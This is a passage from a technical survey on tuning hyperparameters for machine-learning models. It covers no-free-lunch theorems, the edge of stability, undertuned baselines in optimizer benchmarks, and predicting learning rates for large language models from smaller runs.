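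Sterkenburg and Grünwald show, without weighting all problems equally, that for every algorithm that uses only data, there is a problem on which it fails and another such algorithm succeeds. Both sides can accept this weaker result. It rules out a universal algorithm, but it does not show that two ordinary applications need different settings.

The search for good settings has its own no-free-lunch theorem, and Igel and Toussaint give the exact conditions for it in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. In the simplest version, the set of possible problems must include every reshuffling of every problem in it, all equally likely. For example, if validation accuracy on one task rises smoothly to a peak as the learning rate grows and then falls, a task with the same scores in scrambled order must be just as likely. They conclude that classes of practical problems are unlikely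 to meet this condition. Hsu's coarse-then-fine search assumes that good pairs of settings lie close to other good pairs, so it relies on the condition not being met.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure how much structure real problems share by using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 100 bits or more is at most 2^−99, but the labels in real datasets compress well. They showed this by using trained networks as the compressors. They also arranged tables of data, such as airline delay records, into small "images" and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks did well despite the mismatch, and a bound based on description length accounted for most of their accuracy. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave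 exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained language models with random weights were biased toward repetitive sequences.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that choosing a model doesn't require a person to inspect each problem. They state that if a program picks the best of 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples, its validation and test error will differ by less than 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability. The formula printed in their paper gives a smaller gap of 2.4 points. But the calculation only limits how much better the chosen model can look in validation by chance. It does not show that any of the models is good, and the program still has to train and compare them on data from the application. In one experiment, they blended a small image network with a larger one and penalized reliance on the larger. The blend matched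 the better of the two on both small and large data sets, but the strength of the penalty is also a setting that has to be chosen.

*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) narrows the original theorem further. In the textbook version, the worst case has inputs spread evenly over all possibilities, and learning then requires training data that cover at least half of them. The number of possible 64 by 64 pixel grey pictures with 256 shades has almost 10,000 digits, and nearly all such pictures look like noise. The paper shows that the textbook version no longer holds when the inputs are known to be concentrated on fewer possibilities, and replaces it with a theorem for uneven distributions.

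Researchers still dispute whether a preference for simplicity justifies a general-purpose algorithm. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that networks may well prefer simple models, but that calling the preference "simplicity" does not explain why it leads to good predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that simplicity depends on the description language, since almost any preference becomes a preference for short descriptions in some language. The description-length bounds in the previous section also depend on a choice of code, and they are tight only if that code happens to suit the data.

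Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring length relative to everything the builder already knows. They prove that an ideal predictor of this kind, which no computer can run, does worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. Tuning fits this result because the winning pair of C and γ carries a few bits of information about the application, since picking one of 110 pairs takes about seven bits.

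Shared structure explains why one family of networks works on so many tasks and why default settings are often a decent start, but it does not make one group of settings best for every task. The default C and γ came within a point of the tuned result on the physics data but fell well short on the bioinformatics data. The no-free-lunch theorem does not predict how far a default will fall short on a new application, so this has to be tested.

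### Curvature that changes during training

Deep networks need tuning even just to reduce the training loss. The classical rule allows a learning rate below 2/L, where L is an upper limit on the loss's curvature. Measuring the curvature at the start is not enough to set the rate, because the curvature changes during training in response to the learning rate.

Researchers call the curvature in the steepest direction the *sharpness*. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness of networks trained by gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. It rose until it reached 2 divided by the learning rate, then levelled off near that value, which is 200 for a rate of 0.01 and 100 for a rate of 0.02. The loss then fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. Cohen and colleagues saw this across architectures, data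 sets and loss functions, and named it the *edge of stability*. The builder can't choose a learning rate by looking up a fixed L, because L depends partly on the learning rate.

The two-weight network from the previous section, with loss (1 − *ab*)², shows how training can succeed at a learning rate above the classical rule's limit. At *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.3, the sharpness is about 18, so the limit is about 0.11. With a rate of 0.15, *b* overshoots further at each step, and the loss rises from 0.01 to 4.5 in six steps. But these large swings also reduce *a* from 3 to about 1.7, where the sharpness is only about 6. The swings then shrink, and after ten steps the loss is below 0.001. With a rate of 0.3, the same start leads to a loss above 4,000 after four steps, and the loss keeps growing. The classical rule doesn't predict that 0.15 will work, or how far above 0.11 a builder can set the rate.

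In this example, an early burst of instability, called a *catapult*, reduces the curvature. In larger networks, the curvature then slowly rises again, and this rise and the reduction caused by instability balance each other at the edge of stability.

Recent theory describes this balance well for gradient descent, the simplest optimizer. Central Flow (Cohen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bouncing path with a smooth average path plus a term for the size of the bounces. It sets that size at each moment so that the sharpness stays exactly at the threshold. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the bounces, so their size lags behind the sharpness. This lag reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots the threshold and then settles. On a convolutional network (a standard design for images) trained on all its data at every step, both models matched gradient descent on every quantity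 measured. When several directions reached the threshold together, the real sharpness settled somewhat above it, and Edge Flow reproduced only part of the excess.

Most builders use Adam or a variant of it. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that each optimizer has its own stability threshold, which depends on its settings, and that the theory for Adam at the step sizes used in practice was still underdeveloped. *The Road Taken* (2026) tested the usual formula for these thresholds, which multiplies the learning rate, the sharpness and a momentum factor, then divides by two, and should give 1.0 at the edge of stability. The measured values ranged from 0.79 to 21.07 across optimizers and learning rates. A new formula removed most of the differences between optimizers. Researchers are still working to combine the competing descriptions, for example in *Unifying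 Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026).

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained one network with many optimizers at closely spaced learning rates from 0.0000001 to 1. Below the edge of stability, the loss and sharpness changed in nearly the same way with every optimizer. The choice of optimizer mattered only at or near the edge. The study covers a single problem, but if the result holds more widely, a builder cannot reliably compare optimizers at low learning rates.

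These models explain how a given learning rate affects the curvature, but none of them can be used to predict which rate will give the most accurate trained model on new data.

### Settings that depend on one another

*Momentum* makes each step follow a running average of past slopes instead of the latest slope alone. A setting β, between 0 and 1, fixes how much of the old average survives each step. For a quadratic loss with curvature L, training is stable when

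learning rate < 2(1 + β) / ((1 − β)L)

The largest learning rate allowed is 2/L at β = 0, 38/L at β = 0.9, and 78/L at β = 0.95. A builder who tunes the learning rate without momentum and then tries β = 0.9 at the same rate is testing momentum far below the largest rate it allows. The test may show no benefit, and the builder may drop a change that would have helped at a higher rate.

AdamW also links the learning rate to a setting called weight decay. In the usual code, each step also shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1, this shrinking alone would reduce a weight to 37% of its original size over 20,000 steps. Doubling the learning rate would reduce it to 14%, even with the same weight decay.

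Because settings affect one another, builders have to test them in combination. Trying ten values per setting takes 100 runs for two settings and a million for six. Nobody does a million runs on a large network, so builders choose most values by habit and search over only a few settings.

Shulgin measured how quickly the slope changed along the training path of NanoGPT, a small language model. The rate of change varied substantially between layers and between groups of weights, and a mathematical model with a separate constant for each layer fit the measurements better than one with a single constant. Shulgin's convergence theorem for optimizers like Muon therefore uses a constant for each layer. This describes the network more accurately, but it replaces one unknown number with many. Theory explains some of the links between settings, including the one between Muon's approximation and its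 learning rate described in the previous section. Builders can use these links to decide which settings to change together, which reduces the search.

### The boundary between settings that train and settings that diverge

The boundary between settings that work and settings that fail can be too intricate to locate with a few runs on each side. For *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein trained very small networks many times, varying two settings such as the learning rates of two layers, and mapped which runs converged and which diverged. In every configuration he tried, magnifying any part of the boundary revealed more detail, over more than ten orders of magnitude in scale. Near such a boundary, a tiny change in a learning rate can turn a successful run into a failed one, and a slightly larger change can turn it back.

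Sohl-Dickstein explained the irregularity by analogy. Fractals such as the Mandelbrot set come from repeating a simple formula and checking whether the numbers stay bounded, and training also repeats a formula, the update step. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* has since described the first stage of the irregularity in a simple case, two-layer networks with no nonlinear operation. It shows that a stable two-step cycle appears in these networks as the learning rate passes the threshold.

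The two-weight network is of this kind. Its flattest solution, *a* = *b* = 1, has a sharpness of 4, so the learning-rate threshold there is 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.55, starting from *a* = *b* = 1.05, both weights end up alternating between about 1.12 and 0.81, and the loss between about 0.06 and 0.11, so the run neither converges nor diverges. This explains one kind of behaviour near the threshold in a toy network, but it doesn't predict where the boundary lies for a network of practical size.

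The fractal detail matters less in everyday tuning than it might seem from the pictures. Builders usually try learning rates that differ by a factor of two or more, and they can stay away from the boundary if they accept slower training. The detail matters more to anyone trying to calculate the largest safe learning rate exactly, because running the training may be the only reliable way to find out what happens close to the boundary.

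### Three sources of the gap

Some of what builders learn by tuning is about the application, so no theorem about the algorithm can contain it. The SVM shows this, because the theory of its training problem is complete and the best C and γ still differ between data sets. Shulgin gives another example from privacy-preserving training, which clips any slope longer than a threshold. An automatic rule set the threshold so that a fixed share of slopes fell below it. Across six tasks, the threshold sometimes rose during training, sometimes fell and sometimes did both. No fixed threshold could have matched all six, and better mathematics would not have revealed the right thresholds before anyone saw the data.

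Other settings must be tuned because the theory is unfinished. Researchers do not yet fully understand how Adam behaves at the edge of stability, or why a preference for simple models works as well as it does. Qi writes that theory still offers limited practical guidance for choosing settings. Further theoretical work can narrow this part of the gap. If the formula in *The Road Taken* holds up on other networks, it would replace trial and error in finding how stability limits differ between optimizers.

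The rest of the gap remains because some answers exist in principle but take too much computation to obtain. Qi notes that some simple-looking non-convex problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problems grow. Computing time matters for convex problems too. On 20,242 news documents, Hsu and colleagues used a linear kernel, which has no γ to choose. Cross-validating a single value of C took 346 seconds with standard SVM software and 3 seconds with a program built for linear boundaries, which was also slightly more accurate. At those speeds, trying 11 values of C would take about an hour with the standard software and about half a minute with the linear program. Faster software and hardware reduce this part of the gap, but builders have tended to use the freed computation for larger models, for which even a short search takes a lot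 of computing time.

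## How much of measured performance comes from tuning

A method's accuracy depends on its settings, so a comparison of two methods also reflects how well each was tuned. If the inventor of a new method tries fifty settings for it but runs the older method once, with values copied from an old paper, the new method can score higher even if it is no better. Researchers can separate the effect of the method from the effect of tuning by giving every method the same tuning effort. When they have done so, many claimed advances have shrunk or disappeared, and a few have held up.

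### How an undertuned baseline produces a gain

In an invented example, half of method A's possible settings give 90% accuracy and the other half give 91%. One in ten of method B's settings gives 94%, and the rest give 85%. A builder tries *k* settings at random for each method and keeps the best. The chance of missing B's good settings every time is 0.9^*k*, so B's expected best score is 94 − 9 × 0.9^*k*. By the same reasoning, A's is 91 − 0.5^*k*.

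| Settings tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Method B | 85.9% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 94.0% |

A scores higher than B with up to ten trials, after which B scores higher. Suppose B's inventor gives B 50 trials and A only one. The paper then reports a gain of 3.5 points, but a user who can run only five trials of either method would lose 2.3 points by switching to B. Unequal tuning can show a gain even when a method is compared with itself, since B with 50 trials scores about eight points higher than B with one.

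A table like this shows *performance as a function of tuning budget*. It makes the comparison fair because both methods get the same number of trials in each column, and readers can look up the column that matches the number of trials they can run. Researchers don't need to repeat the whole search for every column. They can train a model once with each of, say, 100 random settings, then repeatedly draw *k* of the results at random and average the best scores from the draws.

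Counting trials, however, misses the work of choosing the range they come from, and a good range may reflect months of earlier work. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision. A poorly tuned baseline favors the new optimizer, but the survey also warns that running the new optimizer with AdamW's settings may make it look worse than it is.

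### Re-tests from 2017 to 2020

In the mid-2010s, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network from 1997 that reads text one word at a time. Researchers had reported better scores for several newer designs. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Gábor Melis and colleagues ran a large automatic search for good settings for both the LSTM and the newer designs. With suitable settings for the techniques that prevent memorizing the training text, the standard LSTM beat the newer models. Their main tests used Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2, collections of only one to two million words, so the result does not carry over to today's language models.

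In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. Most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the "non-saturating" version from the original GAN paper, and suggested that a larger computing budget could explain improvements better than changes to the algorithm.

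Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, such as two photographs of the same species of bird. Papers in this field had claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods a decade old. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave and colleagues compared old and new methods under the same conditions, including network and tuning, and found only marginal improvements. Unequal tuning accounts for an unknown part of the difference between the claimed and measured improvements, because earlier papers had also compared methods on different networks.

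### Random seeds in reinforcement learning

The *random seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. In reinforcement learning, runs that differ only in their seeds can score very differently, because a model's early actions affect the data it later learns from.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues studied four popular algorithms on simulated bodies such as Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, and found that random seeds, settings and even the choice of code library all affected the results. In one test, described in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they ran an algorithm ten times with the same settings but different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant according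 to *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, like their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of those splits would look significant at the usual 5% level. Finding one such split therefore shows that a significant-looking difference can arise by chance, but it doesn't tell us how often that happens.

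A standard power calculation estimates how many seeds a comparison needs. If two algorithms' average scores differ by one standard deviation of the scores between runs, a researcher needs about 17 runs of each to detect the difference at the 5% level in four experiments out of five. If the difference is half as large, the number rises to about 64. Five runs of each can reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more.

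Variation between seeds also makes unequal tuning more misleading. If twenty settings are equally good and each gets one run, the best of the twenty will on average score almost 1.9 standard deviations better than the average run. A baseline that gets a single run has no such advantage. Researchers can remove this advantage by training the winning setting again with new seeds and reporting only the new runs.

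### AlgoPerf: a competition with a fixed tuning budget

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, specifies the tuning budget in its rules. Competitors may change the training algorithm but not the network, and are scored on how quickly they reach a set validation result on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. Its eight tasks included image classification, speech recognition and translation.

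In one division, each entry had to use the same range of settings for every task. The organizers drew five settings from that range and counted only the fastest run. They repeated this search with new seeds until they had five results, then took the median. Scoring all the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each.

One newer method, Distributed Shampoo, clearly passed this test. It rescales the slopes for a whole weight matrix together instead of one weight at a time. On average, it trained about 28% faster than the baseline, NAdamW, a version of AdamW with a different form of momentum. The average is rough because it treats an algorithm that missed a target as if it had reached it just after time ran out. No entry reached the target on all eight tasks. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, Shampoo and the baseline each succeeded in at least one of the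 five repetitions and fell just short in others, so a single search could have ended in either success or failure.

The other division allowed no tuning for individual tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, won, running about 8% faster than that division's baseline. It was also about 10% faster than the NAdamW baseline with five trials, on the seven tasks that both completed. Distributed Shampoo, with five trials, led Schedule-Free AdamW by about 24% on the tasks they shared, but that lead combines the benefit of tuning with the difference between the two algorithms.

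*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round with 13 entries and nine tasks, now including a language model. Each entry had to use one group of settings throughout. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first but reached only six of the nine targets. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much longer running average of past slopes to AdamW. The entry's settings phased in this average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average was barely used and second place in effect went to a well-tuned AdamW. A version of AdEMAMix that did use the longer average came twelfth.

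The researchers also investigated why one Muon entry scored 0.42 and another only 0.28. They changed the software framework, how the calculation was spread over processors, and the settings, one after another. The better settings accounted for 60% to 80% of the difference, depending on the order of the changes.

For a wider comparison, they tested 100 random settings of each of four optimizers on all nine tasks. A score of 1 means training reaches the target exactly when the allotted time ends, and 2 means it takes half that time. The table gives averages over the tasks, and a setting "fails" if its average is 0.2 or less.

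| Optimizer | Number of settings tuned | Share of trials that fail | Median trial | Best single choice for all tasks | Best choice for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.43 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.06 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.00 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

DiLoCo, which periodically applies an extra momentum step on top of ordinary AdamW steps, behaves like the forgiving method A. It has the highest expected score with five trials or fewer, but NAdamW and Muon overtake it as the budget grows. Tuning Muon separately for each task also more than doubles its speed. The figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic, because they use the best of 100 runs for each task and the researchers projected finishing times for runs that missed the target. The failure rates depend on the ranges of settings the researchers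 searched.

Even with equal tuning, the ranking depends on how hard the targets are. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, the better Muon entry rose from sixth place to first.

### Claimed speed-ups for training language models

Several papers claim that new optimizers train language models to a given loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims by comparing eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. The usual amount of training text is about 20 tokens per weight, and the main experiments used one to eight times that amount.

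Many of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the speed-ups claimed for the new optimizers. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

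Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. In one example, changing the batch size and the length of the initial rise in the learning rate lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

That improvement is only about 1%, but small differences in loss correspond to large differences in computing. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that loss may fall only as fast as computing^(−0.05). With that exponent, a speed-up of 1.4 times corresponds to a loss 1.7% lower, because 1.4^0.05 is about 1.017. The 1% improvement would be worth a speed-up of about 1.24 times. A slightly undertuned baseline is therefore enough to produce an impressive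 claimed speed-up.

To measure speed-ups directly, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training text. They used the curve to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, then divided that by the amount the other optimizer had used. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest all multiply the slopes by matrices, as Muon, Shampoo and a related optimizer called SOAP do. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million weights and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, the advantage no longer showed in accuracy on ten benchmarks, which averaged 67.2% for AdamW and 67.0% for Muon.

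SOAP's inventors had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and their claimed speed-up of 1.4 times came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. Another optimizer, Sophia, was also compared with an AdamW baseline whose learning rate had been tuned, but the code did not fully shuffle the training text. This flaw made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With properly shuffled text, Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models below 500 million weights.

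The ranking of the optimizers also changed with the length of training. Muon led in the shorter runs, but SOAP and another matrix-based method, Kron, overtook it when training used eight times the usual amount of text. Loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate fell, so comparing optimizers halfway through training could give the wrong winner.

Qiu and colleagues dispute the finding that the advantage fades with size. They measured a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. Researchers usually predict the settings for large models from smaller ones. When Qiu and colleagues chose Muon's settings with a prediction rule suited to AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion weights fell below 1.1 times. They think poor predictions like this probably explain why other studies saw the advantage disappear.

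The explanation is plausible. At 1.2 billion weights, Wen and colleagues checked their predictions with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been further from the best. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Qiu and colleagues used much smaller batches and compared speeds at about 20 tokens per weight, whereas the figure of 1.1 times comes from runs with eight times as much text. Under the exponent above, the disagreement amounts to a difference in loss of little more than 1%.

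A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again found a speed-up of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion weights. MuonH, a modified version that holds the size of each weight matrix fixed, kept an advantage of 20 to 30%, which grew with longer training. MuonH also beat AdamW at eight billion weights, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the settings for both by hand.

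Newer methods sometimes win even when all methods are tuned equally. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares seven optimizers on models that generate text, pictures or molecules by gradually removing noise. The researchers tuned each optimizer with the same procedure and retrained each winning configuration with three random seeds. No rival beat AdamW, the older method, on text8, a text collection, or on CelebA-64, a set of small pictures of faces. On LM1B, a larger text collection, Muon and MARS-M beat AdamW by six to seven points in perplexity, which measures roughly how many words a model is choosing between.

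### When changing the data helps more than tuning

Tuning can also improve performance very little, especially if someone has already found reasonable settings. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained language models on only 200 million tokens of Arabic text, which the models had to read many times. They compared two remedies for this shortage: searching over the learning rate and weight decay, and adding English text. The study took about 1,000 training runs on models with 150 million to 1.43 billion weights.

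They searched 25 combinations of starting settings on the smallest model and used a formula to adjust the best one for larger models. The table shows how much each remedy lowered the loss on new Arabic text, compared with training on Arabic alone with those settings.

| Model size | Further tuning, Arabic only | Adding English, no further tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 600 million | 0.9% | 8.7% |
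| 1.43 billion | 3.1% | 12.9% |

With English text added to the training data, further tuning lowered the loss by less than 1% at every size. At 380 and 600 million weights, a broad range of combinations of learning rate and weight decay worked almost equally well, including the starting settings. The 600-million-weight model with added English beat the 1.43-billion-weight model trained on Arabic alone, even after a separate search for the larger model's best settings. Adding English did not help at 150 million weights.

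The comparison holds the amount of Arabic text fixed, but not the amount of computing. The largest models trained on up to 97 billion tokens with English and at most 20 billion without it. That is reasonable if Arabic text is scarce and computing is not, which is the case the study addresses. The share of English is also a setting, determined by a limit on Arabic repetition, and the researchers tried seven values of that limit. Their result is therefore better evidence about which settings are worth tuning than about whether tuning is necessary.

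The loss became more sensitive to tuning as the models grew. At 1.43 billion weights, small changes to the learning rate and weight decay around the starting settings affected the loss about as much as changes to the data mixture, although the starting settings still came within 0.6% of the best loss. The loss also did not reflect the full benefit of tuning. On school science questions translated into Arabic, adding English data raised the largest model's accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, and further tuning raised it by another 3.7.

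## Predicting good settings from smaller training runs

Developers of the largest language models have little choice but to predict good settings from smaller models, as Jeha and colleagues did. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so trying five learning rates at that size would mean paying for five training runs.

Developers have two main ways to predict the best learning rate. *Fitting* means measuring the best rate in a series of small runs, drawing a curve through the results and extending it to the target size. *Maximal update parameterization* (μP) rescales the starting weights and learning rates layer by layer, so the base learning rate that suits a narrow network also suits a wide one.

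### Fitting a curve

Most fits assume a power law:

best learning rate = c × N^(−a) × D^(−b)

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the small runs determine c, a and b. The relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Suppose that for a model of fixed size the best rate is 0.004 with one billion tokens and 0.002 with eight billion. Multiplying the number of tokens by eight halved the best rate, so b is 1/3, and the line predicts a best rate of 0.001 for 64 billion tokens.

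*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a law to language models of 0.55 to 3 billion weights and got a = 0.22 and b = 0.35. Doubling the model's size therefore lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the training text lowers it by about 22%. The fit is purely empirical and doesn't explain why the exponents have these values or how far the law holds.

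### Why the best learning rate depends on width

The idea behind μP is easiest to see in a single hidden layer. Each number *h* in the layer's output is a weighted sum of the *n* numbers from the layer before, where *n* is the width:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For simplicity, let every *x* be 1 or −1. The starting weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√*n*. Random terms partly cancel, so the sum of *n* terms is only about √*n* times as large as one term, and *h* starts with a typical size of 1 at any width.

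The changes from a training step add up instead of cancelling. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is its slope with respect to *h* times that weight's *x*. Adam rescales the slopes, so it moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, and only the direction depends on the data. If a higher *h* would lower the loss, a weight rises by η where its *x* is 1 and falls by η where its *x* is −1. Either way, weight times *x* rises by η, so the sum over all n weights rises by n × η.

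| Width | Typical starting weight | Learning rate | Change in *h* after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.512 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 4.096 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.000125 | 0.512 |

At width 512, one step changes *h* by about half its typical size. At width 4,096, the same learning rate changes it by about four times its typical size, which would overwhelm what the layer had computed before. The wider layer has eight times as many terms, so dividing the learning rate by eight brings the change back to 0.512.

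Other layers need different rules. The *embedding layer* is a table that turns each token into a list of *n* numbers. The network looks up one row and doesn't add anything across the width, so a step of η changes each number by η at any width. Under μP, the embedding keeps its learning rate of 0.001 at width 4,096, while the hidden layers drop to 0.000125. The builder tunes one base rate on the narrow network, then uses the rules to convert it for each layer of the wide one.

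Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived μP while studying what infinitely wide networks can learn. They and other colleagues turned it into a tuning method in *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer*, which appeared in 2021 and 2022. They tuned a model with 13 million weights and used the settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. They also tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. This second round of tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. Both large models beat the published results for their size, which showed that the transferred settings were good but not that they were the best available.

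The derivation relies on assumptions that real training breaks. It assumes that the number of steps and the amount of data stay fixed while the width grows without limit, and that each step lines up fully with the layer's inputs, as in the example above. On the next batch the *x*s are different, so some of the terms cancel. If the step and the inputs were unrelated, the change would grow only as √n, and going from a width of 512 to 4,096 would require dividing the rate by 2.8 instead of 8. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) notes that the measured alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that the best rate transfers across width came only in 2026, from Soufiane Hayou, and it covers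 networks without any nonlinear operation.

### How much of μP's benefit comes from the embedding layer

μP often works even where its assumptions fail, so Kalra and Barkeshli tried to find which part of it matters. They compared it with a standard setup in which all layers share one learning rate, set in inverse proportion to the width. With AdamW, the two differ in four ways: the learning rate of the embedding, the learning rate of the normalization layers (which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size), the starting weights of the output layer, and the scaling of the scores in *attention*, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. The researchers tested all 16 combinations of these choices on language models with widths from 128 to 2,048.

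Raising the embedding's learning rate was enough to make the standard setup match μP. The loss varied as smoothly with the learning rate, errors in the predicted rate raised the loss no more at large widths, and the final loss was about as low. Lowering the embedding's rate in μP brought the instability back. This fits the derivation, because dividing every learning rate by eight to protect the hidden layers also makes the embedding learn eight times more slowly, though it doesn't need the reduction.

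When the researchers slowed the embedding layer's learning partway through a μP run, the loss was still 0.1 to 0.2 higher at the end, and slowing it earlier raised the loss more. By comparison, Wen and colleagues lowered the loss by 0.035 in the example where they retuned AdamW.

Kalra and Barkeshli trained models of up to about a billion weights and used only one random seed per configuration, so small differences among the 16 combinations mean little. The embedding result is more convincing because it is large and appears both when they add the change and when they remove it. The attention scaling was harder to interpret because adding it to the standard setup and removing it from μP both made errors in the predicted rate more harmful as the network widened.

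### Fitting against μP at larger scale

Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights. For the fit, they trained models of four sizes on about 120 billion tokens each and extrapolated the losses to 500 billion. For μP, they tuned one model of 2 billion weights. They then used each method to set the learning rate for a model of 4 billion weights and one of 12 billion, and trained both on 500 billion tokens.

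The fitted rate did better at both sizes. After training on a further 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, the 4-billion-weight model with the fitted rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, and the μP version scored 42.2%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in which guessing gives 25%. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, the fitted-rate model scored 42.8% and the μP version 40.6%.

These gaps are small, and μP's width rule may not be their cause. Zhou and colleagues combined it with published corrections for depth, weight decay and training length, and a flaw in any of these could have lowered the score. At 4 billion weights, we can rule out just the depth correction, because that model differed from the tuned one only in width.

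Fitting the curve also took a lot of computing. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. If the researchers tried all seven learning rates in their search range at each of the four sizes, the search took about nine tenths as much computing as the 12-billion-weight run. That much computing is easier to justify if a developer reuses the curve for several models.

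Zhou and colleagues also searched for separate learning rates for the embedding, the hidden layers, the output layer and the router, which chooses the blocks for each token. They found no useful gain over a single rate, which seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli. Zhou and colleagues attribute their result to newer designs being more stable. Their models normalize the numbers that attention compares, a step called QK-norm. With that step, attention scores did not grow with width under the standard setup. When the researchers left it out of the calculation, the scores grew as μP's inventors had described. This explains why attention was stable, but it doesn't directly explain the disagreement about the embedding. The two studies also used different architectures and starting weights. Testing the embedding's rate with and without QK-norm would help settle the disagreement.

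### When the fitted line bends

In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the line is straight. They trained models in the style of GPT-2, an older language model, using 22 to 707 million weights and 5 to 100 billion tokens. Lines fitted to the smaller runs predicted learning rates that were too low for the larger ones.

They trace the bend to the length of the weights, treating a layer's weights as a single arrow. If a normalization layer follows, doubling every weight leaves the output unchanged, so only the arrow's direction matters. A step of a given size turns a short arrow more than a long one. Yang and colleagues call the change in direction per step the *effective learning rate*.

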